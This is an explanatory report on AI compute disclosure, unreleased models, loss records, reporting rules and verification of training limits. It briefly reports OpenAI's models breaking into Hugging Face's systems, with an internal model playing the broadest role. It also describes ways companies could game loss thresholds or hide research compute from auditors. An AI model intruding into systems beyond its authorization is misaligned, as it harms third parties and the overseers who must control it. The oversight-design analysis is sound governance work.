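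Google could change DeepMind's share by moving chips between divisions. If it gave DeepMind all 4 million chips, DeepMind would have 2.3 times OpenAI's stock. By the date-shift formula, that is equivalent to about six months at fivefold growth. Google would have to abandon its cloud customers and much of its advertising business to do this, so six months is an extreme upper limit.

Compute can also move between companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Satellite images would not have shown this transfer, even though the first site alone was equivalent to about a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025.

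These estimates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a figure that was accurate six months ago is now about half the true amount.

### Small training runs on large stocks

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, in many cases far less.

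At 40 percent utilization, 1.2 million H100e perform

1.2 million × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4.8 × 10^20 operations a second.

The chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could therefore have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. In three months they could have performed 37 times as much computation, or 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. An outsider who assumed that Anthropic used only a fifth of its chips for training, the share in Dean's forecast, would still have overestimated the size of the run by a factor of about seven.

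Overestimating the compute used in a training run can lead forecasters to predict the next capability too late. Suppose they believed that a Claude model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4 did, when it took 10^26. They would underestimate the efficiency of Anthropic's methods fivefold, and so overestimate the compute it needs for the next capability by the same factor. If Anthropic then expanded its next run to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the capability could arrive a year earlier than they expected, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year. Smuggling probably gains China less time than that. This scenario assumes that larger runs would be worthwhile for Anthropic, which may have kept its runs small because larger models are slower and more expensive to serve.

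### Models that the public has not seen

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and general capability. It ends with three models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. According to 机器之心, the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI's record also ends with an unreleased model. Mowshowitz notes that it is a further step beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, the last public model on the chart.

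Models released since August may be as good as an August model that is still private in December, so the public isn't necessarily four months behind. A more direct comparison is possible with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which published a study of Anthropic's internal progress in November. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that two internal models in METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Anthropic was gaining 29 points a year, so this lead amounts to about three weeks. But dprkay suspects that each pair came from the same pretrained model, in which case the comparison provides little information about Anthropic's next generation.

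A forecaster who extrapolates from public models will predict too late a date for when a capability first exists. The error will equal the time between a model's development and its release. If that delay stays the same, predictions of when the public will get the capability are unaffected.

Internal records may also show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025. It thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but lacked decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). OpenAI reported in September that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That figure measures how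 much work the machines do, and their effect on the speed of research could be much smaller.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic may simply have made the same change about a year later. Anthropic's acceleration is also visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public score that combines many benchmarks, so outsiders could find it without internal data.

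If nostalgebraist is right, secrecy hid the cause of the acceleration more than its size. The cause matters for forecasts because a new training method might double the pace once, while AI that improves AI research could keep increasing it.

Private data can also point to later dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how well AI did their employees' real work. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from public benchmarks implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's data showed, and 41 times longer than Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so people who only see benchmark scores can easily overestimate how close AI is to automating research.

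### What OpenAI's loss record changed

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a much better view of its pretraining when Pachocki published the loss of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. OpenAI had held this code out of training, so the models could not have memorized it.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

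L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A loss of L means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L). This probability was 40 percent for GPT-4, which had a loss of about 0.91, and 47 percent for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, which had a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki's window for further transformative capabilities, 0.70 to 0.68, corresponds to about 50 percent.

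OpenAI's base models improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss then began to fall quickly. Cotra and Denain, working with Cunningham at METR, got their sevenfold figure by fitting two connected straight lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which began in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the calculation.

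The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The estimate is based on only 13 models over four years, so a single unusual one could change the result considerably.

There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is unlikely but points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so newer models could have a higher loss per token even if they predict the whole text equally well. This might have hidden some of the progress between 2023 and 2025,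 but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

A bigger puzzle is that general capability did not accelerate at the same time. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at the same pretraining loss, open models still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall. The other half of their progress would then come with lower loss. If OpenAI's progress divided the same way, a sevenfold faster fall in loss should have made its capability grow about four times as fast, but neither index shows anything like that.

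On December 5, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and that improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. According to Techkoll, they presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than METR's reports. It could explain why scores kept rising while pretraining was flat. If the hypothesis is right, outsiders who followed only the indexes could miss a large change in pretraining.

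### How much the dates could move

A forecast based on loss alone depends heavily on whether it uses OpenAI's old or new rate. The table shows how long loss would take to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window. The middle row assumes that the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 took three and a half years.

| Rate of progress | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
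| METR's line for 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 33 months | 44 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 17 months | 22 months |
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

A forecaster who knew the record only up to the end of 2025 would have predicted dates more than two years later than one who knew the whole record. No calculation of how far hidden chips shift the dates has produced an effect this large. But the forecasts in the first and last rows are both questionable, because one assumes that a stall will continue and the other assumes that a sudden recovery will.

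gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, argues for something like the middle row. People who followed the industry already knew that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. The timing fits METR's break almost exactly. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used the compute it had gained in the meantime. Once it has used up that backlog, progress should slow down again.

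This seems the best explanation for much of the drop, and gw is right that it needs no sudden acceleration from AI doing research, though it doesn't rule out some help from AI. Anthropic's record is a partial check, since its pretraining had not stalled. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This would be expected if OpenAI was mainly catching up while something else gave both companies a smaller boost. However, the two companies use different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

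Outsiders knew roughly what was happening from the rumors, but not how much it mattered. Before November, they had no measurement of the improvement, no date for the break and no record showing that OpenAI's base models had barely improved for so long. They still don't know how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

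### Reasons for secrecy and the replies

The most obvious reason for keeping these numbers private is competition. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety standards more urgent. A competitor that also knew the FLOP behind each model could estimate how efficient OpenAI's methods were and judge whether a line of research was worth copying.

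Companies can avoid some of this drawback by publishing less detailed records. Mowshowitz argues that scores do not need to be comparable between companies at first, because how each company's models change over time matters most. OpenAI's record is of this kind, and it was enough to reveal the break. Disclosure by one company can also make it easier for others to disclose. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores, and Kaplan did so four days later, saying he was responding in kind.

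Security is a better reason for hiding methods than for hiding scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that methods a company has discovered but not yet used could leak or be stolen, and so speed up other developers. A loss figure would help a thief much less because it contains no instructions for achieving the same result, though it could show which company's methods are most worth stealing.

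Companies can also show sensitive data to an outside evaluator without publishing it, as Anthropic did with METR, but others then have to take much of the evaluator's conclusion on trust. METR's study was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The redactions make it hard for anyone else to test an alternative such as nostalgebraist's.

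Published numbers would become less reliable if regulators or companies used them to limit training. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could then make its loss look worse on purpose. In their most extreme example, a model never uses the letter Z and gives it a probability of zero. The model's loss would be infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would probably notice this trick, but they might need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

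### How far behind the public is

Evidence from 2026 suggests that public knowledge of what AI can do usually lags behind companies' best internal models by between a few weeks and about four months. The low end is based on the three-week gap between paired internal and public models at Anthropic. The high end is based on the age of Anthropic's oldest unreleased model, and is probably an overestimate for the reason already given. Competition helps keep the delay short, because a company earns nothing from customers on a model they can't use.

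Knowledge of how companies make progress lags further behind. The record of the February break in OpenAI's loss was published nine months later. A forecaster who relied on capability scores would have been much less than nine months behind, since those scores kept rising at about the same rate. One who needed to know whether pretraining still worked could have been wrong by a year or more.

The delay between developing a model and releasing it could also grow. If a company kept its best models for its own research, public scores would stop rising while its internal progress continued, and outsiders might mistake this for a slowdown. Even if the delay stayed at three months, it would hide twice as much progress when AI was improving twice as fast.

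## Reporting rules and the proposal for audited compute accounts

Governments could help the public learn about AI companies' training runs sooner by requiring the companies to report on them. The European Union and California already require some reports, and New York will do so from January 2027. But regulators keep most of the details confidential, and none of these laws requires companies to publish how much compute they have or how they divide it up. In November 2026, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies publish how they divide up their compute and let outside auditors check the figures.

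### The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates text, speech, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

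A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. This rule remains in the European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to July 2026. The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of such a model some other way, it can classify the model itself, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the notice must include the estimated compute and the method of calculation.

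The two-week notification period can start before training ends. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers plan large training runs carefully and allocate the compute in advance, so they know early that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission could therefore learn about a training run well before forecasters do. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not to disclose how much compute was used to train them.

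Companies that modify someone else's model have more freedom. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

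Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

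An incident in July had already shown how little the EU might hear about models that companies don't release. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later found that the model with the broadest role was one it used only internally. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

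The Act may not cover models that a company keeps in-house, because its rules apply to models placed on the EU market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. If they are exempt, the Commission has no right to be notified about the models that matter most for dating the first dangerous capability.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), from October, describes criticism that enforcement was too slow and had too few resources.

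### American rules, mandatory and voluntary

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that would have been more useful to forecasters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second in a single data center, or about 100,000 H100e. Huawei's Horinger site would have fallen slightly short of this, and Colossus 2 would have exceeded it by a factor of 11.

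These reports would have gone to the government, not to the public. A regulation that would have made them quarterly was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No federal law has replaced it, so the main mandatory rules in the United States now come from states.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These companies must publish a report when they release a new model of that size. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential,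 and none of these documents has to include the training compute or the number of chips.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53, so it has the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

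The White House has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The first deadlines were set on December 3. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

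| Rule | Who is covered | Who receives the information | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August |
| US executive order of 2023 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and owners of clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Commerce Department | Not in force since January 2025 |
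| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The public and a state office | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | The public and a state office | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six named companies | Outside auditors | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 |

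The accord could matter for AI forecasts. Its first deadlines concern safety teams and internal controls, but by January all six companies should have auditors who could also check computing records.

### What forecasters can see

Forecasters can read the California safety frameworks and model reports, and will be able to read the EU's list. These documents help show which models exist and how developers test them. To estimate compute, forecasters still depend on financial filings, satellite images and whatever companies choose to disclose.

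Developers have used nondisclosure agreements, shell companies and code names to keep AI data centers secret, and in 2026 some states began to ban this secrecy, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*. Satellite surveys can often measure a site without identifying its owner, and these bans could help fill that gap. They would not show who rents the chips inside or what those chips are used for.

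The Commission could help with little burden on the companies, for example by publishing a yearly count of the models trained with more than 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, without naming them. This would give forecasters an independent check on how quickly training runs are growing.

### Why fixed thresholds lose meaning

Legislators chose compute as a trigger because developers can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But as methods improve, a model just below the threshold becomes more capable every year. If methods become a times more efficient each year, then after t years a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is as capable as one that would originally have needed

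10^25 × a^t FLOP.

The AI Act became law in August 2024, about 2.3 years ago. If training efficiency has tripled each year since, a model just below the EU threshold today matches one that would have needed 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP then, which is above the American thresholds. If efficiency has grown tenfold each year, the equivalent is about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. To keep covering models as capable as those at the threshold in 2024, the EU would have to lower it to between 5 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The bottom of that range is below the 10^23 FLOP the Commission uses to recognize a general-purpose model.

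DeepSeek's models show how close this problem already is. Pretraining V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The Act also counts later training, which may have put the model over the threshold. But V4.1-Flash's base model was about as good and took less than half as much compute to pretrain.

The American threshold has a similar problem. Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 at less than 10^26 FLOP. If his figure includes all the training that SB 53 counts, those models were not "frontier models" under California law, and Anthropic did not have to publish reports on them. The company would still count as a frontier developer if it had ever started a larger run.

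The thresholds are now small compared with the leading companies' computing power. At 40 percent utilization, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four hours and 10^26 in about 40. More and more ordinary models will cross the EU threshold, and some dangerous ones may stay below it.

A limit on training compute also does not measure the compute a model uses after training. *Beyond the threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is a problem because a model can gain dangerous abilities by using more compute while it answers.

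The laws allow for some of this. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, its number of users or the tools it can use, among other reasons. It can also change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Both laws still depend on somebody noticing that a small model is dangerous, and a developer below the threshold does not have to send the notice that would start the process.

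### How compute accounts would work

Another way to avoid the problem is to regulate whole companies instead of individual models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company account for all its compute and publish how it was used. They call this Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, or VCAD.

The company would first log every job on its chips. The log would show who ran each job, when, for how many hours and on which type of chip, along with the model, data or code involved. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent. For customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their text, the company would record only how much text it processed.

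The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. The most important category is capabilities research, which covers training better models, running experiments to improve methods and generating training data. A project that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle.

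About every two weeks, an AI company would publish the share of its compute in each category, its methods and an estimate of the error. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest first publishing the figures as part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Later, they would like companies to disclose them in financial reports or under a new law, where a false statement would have more serious consequences.

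They give an example of these accounts, with a second version for a company that has deliberately slowed its research.

| Use of compute | Normal research | Slowed research |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
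| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts toward capabilities, so the total for improving AI falls from 66 to 20 percent.

People will argue about how to sort the jobs. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede that the boundary of capabilities research is fuzzy. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but then a company couldn't get credit for moving chips to safety research or to serving customers.

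An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), was designed to make the distinction less important by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But it might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

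The November proposal includes a smaller dose of publicity. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose a tenth of that compute were really going to capabilities research, and readers would recognize such a project half the time. The chance of exposing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)^30 = 79 percent.

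This calculation depends heavily on the readers. If they recognized only one mislabeled project in ten, the chance would fall to 26 percent.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too weak if companies were under real pressure to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. Nobody has tried this at a large AI company, so the figure is more a design target than a measurement.

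### Slowing AI with a cap on research

VCAD is the first half of a plan to slow AI down. In the second half, companies would limit the share of compute they use to improve AI. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement expected during takeoff, by about a year.

The threshold model gives a similar answer. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts research compute 4.4-fold. If a company's total compute kept growing fivefold a year, its research compute would be back at its old level after

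ln 4.4 / ln 5 = 0.92 years,

or 11 months. A company that had been using only 40 percent for this research would need about seven months. This is a rough check, because the formula leaves out AI's contribution to its own development. Less research compute would also slow the discovery of better methods, which could make the delay longer.

The estimate assumes that the cap starts almost immediately and that the leading companies all obey it. No law requires this, and if one leading company refused, that company would largely determine when the first dangerous capability arrived. Undetected research would also shorten the delay. If the 6 percent error meant that companies could hide 6 percent of their total compute, research could use 21 percent under a 15 percent cap, and the delay in the formula would drop from 11 months to between eight and nine. The same error would matter much less without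 a cap, because research would already use 66 percent.

Research that officially has another purpose could have a similar effect. In modeling its August proposal, the AI Futures Project left 5 percent of compute for capabilities research and assumed that safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5 percent would. Doubling the effective share would bring dates forward by about five months in the threshold model.

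Dean and Larsen published their plan quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year would most likely not be long enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he considers them fairly easy to game. He also doubts that regular reports can keep up, and asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Accounts every two weeks would reduce that problem if auditors could check them fast enough. Leicht would combine limits on resources with safety requirements and limits on the speed of progress.

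A fixed cap also gains most of its delay while AI is relatively weak and less later in takeoff, when extra time would be most valuable, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August. A deployment lag would instead let companies use only models that are several months old for AI research. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block companies from using new models internally. In their reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find the two policies about equally good but slightly prefer the cap. Ideally, they would use both, because the cap works immediately and the lag has more effect later.

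Compute accounts would be useful for either policy. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI development can fail if a company has unmonitored compute. An auditor enforcing a deployment lag, for example, would need to know that no unrecorded chips were running the newest model.

Lifland also explains why delaying training runs is not enough. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the company could apply them all at once when the delay ended. OpenAI may have done something like this by accident in 2026, if its sudden improvement in pretraining came from two years of accumulated methods. Forecasters who saw only the delayed training runs would expect steady progress and be surprised by the jump.

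### What audited shares would add to forecasts

Even without a cap, regular accounts would show forecasters when a company moved chips into research, which they couldn't tell from the total number of chips. If the share of chips used for research rose from 40 to 66 percent, research compute would be 1.65 times as large, an increase that would take nearly four months if compute were growing fivefold a year.

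However, the published shares would not show the size of a training run, so an outsider could still make the sevenfold mistake described earlier for Claude. The auditors would have the records needed to correct it, and companies could let them publish the total FLOP of each major run after a delay. This would make it easier to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

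Forecasters would also need to know the company's total stock of computing power. Lifland thinks auditors should verify this total as well as the shares, and it may be more useful for forecasts than the shares are. If Google DeepMind reported that 66 percent of its stock went to improving AI, Epoch AI's range for the total would put that portion between 660,000 and 1.65 million H100e. At fivefold growth a year, it would take nearly seven months to get from the low figure to the high one.

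## Checking training runs under an international agreement

A government can order its own AI companies, but not a rival's, to open their records to an auditor, and it has little reason to trust an auditor the rival picked. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want evidence about the other's data centers that it could check for itself.

Satellite images can't show whether a cluster is serving a chatbot or training a model far beyond an agreed limit. To tell the difference, inspectors need information from the chips or from the people who run them. Researchers have designed several ways to collect this information without exposing the owner's secrets, and by late 2026 engineers were testing a few on real hardware.

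### Records kept during training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design for these checks. Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Software built into each chip would pause the chip's work at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Even a small change to the file changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the file. The owner would keep the weights, but the hash would be stored where the owner couldn't alter it. An inspector could later ask for the weights and check that they give the same hash.

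An inspector can learn little from a fragment of weights about how a model was trained, so the owner would also keep a transcript of each training run. The transcript would contain the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the inspector would receive only hashes of the transcript. The owner would reveal the transcript itself later, inside a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

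The inspector would choose some pairs of neighboring checkpoints from the training transcript. Using a computing cluster, the inspector would load the first checkpoint of each pair, repeat the training steps between them and compare the result with the second. The match can only be approximate, because small hardware errors make identical runs diverge. If the transcript passes, the inspector can use it to determine how much compute the run used and what data went into it, and can test the finished model in the same cluster.

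Repeating a few segments is much cheaper than repeating the whole run. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and a tenth of them are false. Re-running 30 at random would hit at least one false segment with probability

1 − 0.9^30 = 96 percent,

for 3 percent of the original compute. This assumes that every false segment fails the comparison. Shavit leaves that as an open problem, since nobody had a test that was both efficient and provably secure.

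Reinforcement learning is harder to check than pretraining. Before a pretraining run starts, the owner can fix the data and hand over a hash of it, which makes it much harder to construct a false transcript. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become training data, so the owner can't fix the data in advance. This gap has become more serious since 2023, because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress in AI.

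Inspectors would also need a record of every chip and its owner, starting at the factory. In Shavit's proposal, whoever held a chip would be responsible for it until it reached its final owner.

The scheme works best for chips that are built with the right security features. Shavit was already worried about the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023, many of which lacked these features. By the end of 2025, the world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips, so a scheme that depended on new chips would take years to cover most of the stock.

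### How many chips to inspect

An inspector does not have to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the list took part in a forbidden training run, and that examining any one of them would reveal it. A randomly chosen chip misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n chips all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. To have probability P of catching the violation, the inspector therefore needs

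n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

random samples.

| Share of chips in the forbidden run | 90 percent chance of detection | 95 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 samples | 29 | 44 |
| 1 percent | 230 samples | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,302 samples | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the stock, so 299 are enough to catch a 1 percent violation whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. But a training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger stock, and so takes more samples to catch. A run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 30 days would occupy at least 39,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The run would take up 2.2 percent of that stock, and about 135 samples would catch it with 95 percent probability.

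This gives inspectors an agreed figure for their chance of finding a violation, which inspectors in Iraq did not have in 2003. The figure covers only chips on the list and does not account for hidden sites.

Shavit adds a correction for chips that took part in a run but by chance recorded no weights. If a chip records its weights every ten days on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent, so 0.95f replaces f in the formula.

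A run of about 10^25 FLOP would use only 0.04 percent of 10 million H100s. A 90 percent chance of detecting it would take about 6,300 samples a month, or 77,000 a year. Shavit also considered 10 million chips that were each three times as fast. The run would then need a third as many chips, and the number of samples would rise to 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That case assumes a world stock of 30 million H100e. The real stock has probably passed that during 2026, so the estimate is still about the right size.

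Inspectors could be confident of catching only training runs of at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the limit. A record made during the first 10^25 FLOP would not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there legally. Twice the limit is about a twenty-fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases by a factor of 25 in two years. More efficient training methods would make up for a 25-fold reduction in compute in slightly less than three years if efficiency tripled each year, or in 17 months if it grew tenfold each year. To offset these gains, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each threefold cut would triple the number of inspections.

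### Six layers of verification

Sampling works only if the list of chips is complete and the evidence on each chip is sound. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, examines how states could become confident of both when each assumes the other may cheat. It covers rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

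Inspectors have to answer several separate questions. When a state declares a training run, they have to confirm that the run happened as described and that the finished model has the properties claimed for it, such as a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. They also have to account for everything else the known data centers did, in case some of it went unreported. Finally, they have to establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large collection of chips spread over many places. Answering one of these questions does not help with the others. For example, a state could describe its declared run honestly and still conduct a second, undeclared run nearby.

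Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Most detailed view of the chip's work | A state may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared jobs | Owners could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
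| Analog sensors | Measure power use and similar signals, to check that declared jobs add up to the total | Owners could add them to existing chips | Needs separate trusted chips to re-run declared jobs |
| Whistleblower programs | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
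| National intelligence | Use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Needs little cooperation | Hard for third parties to confirm |

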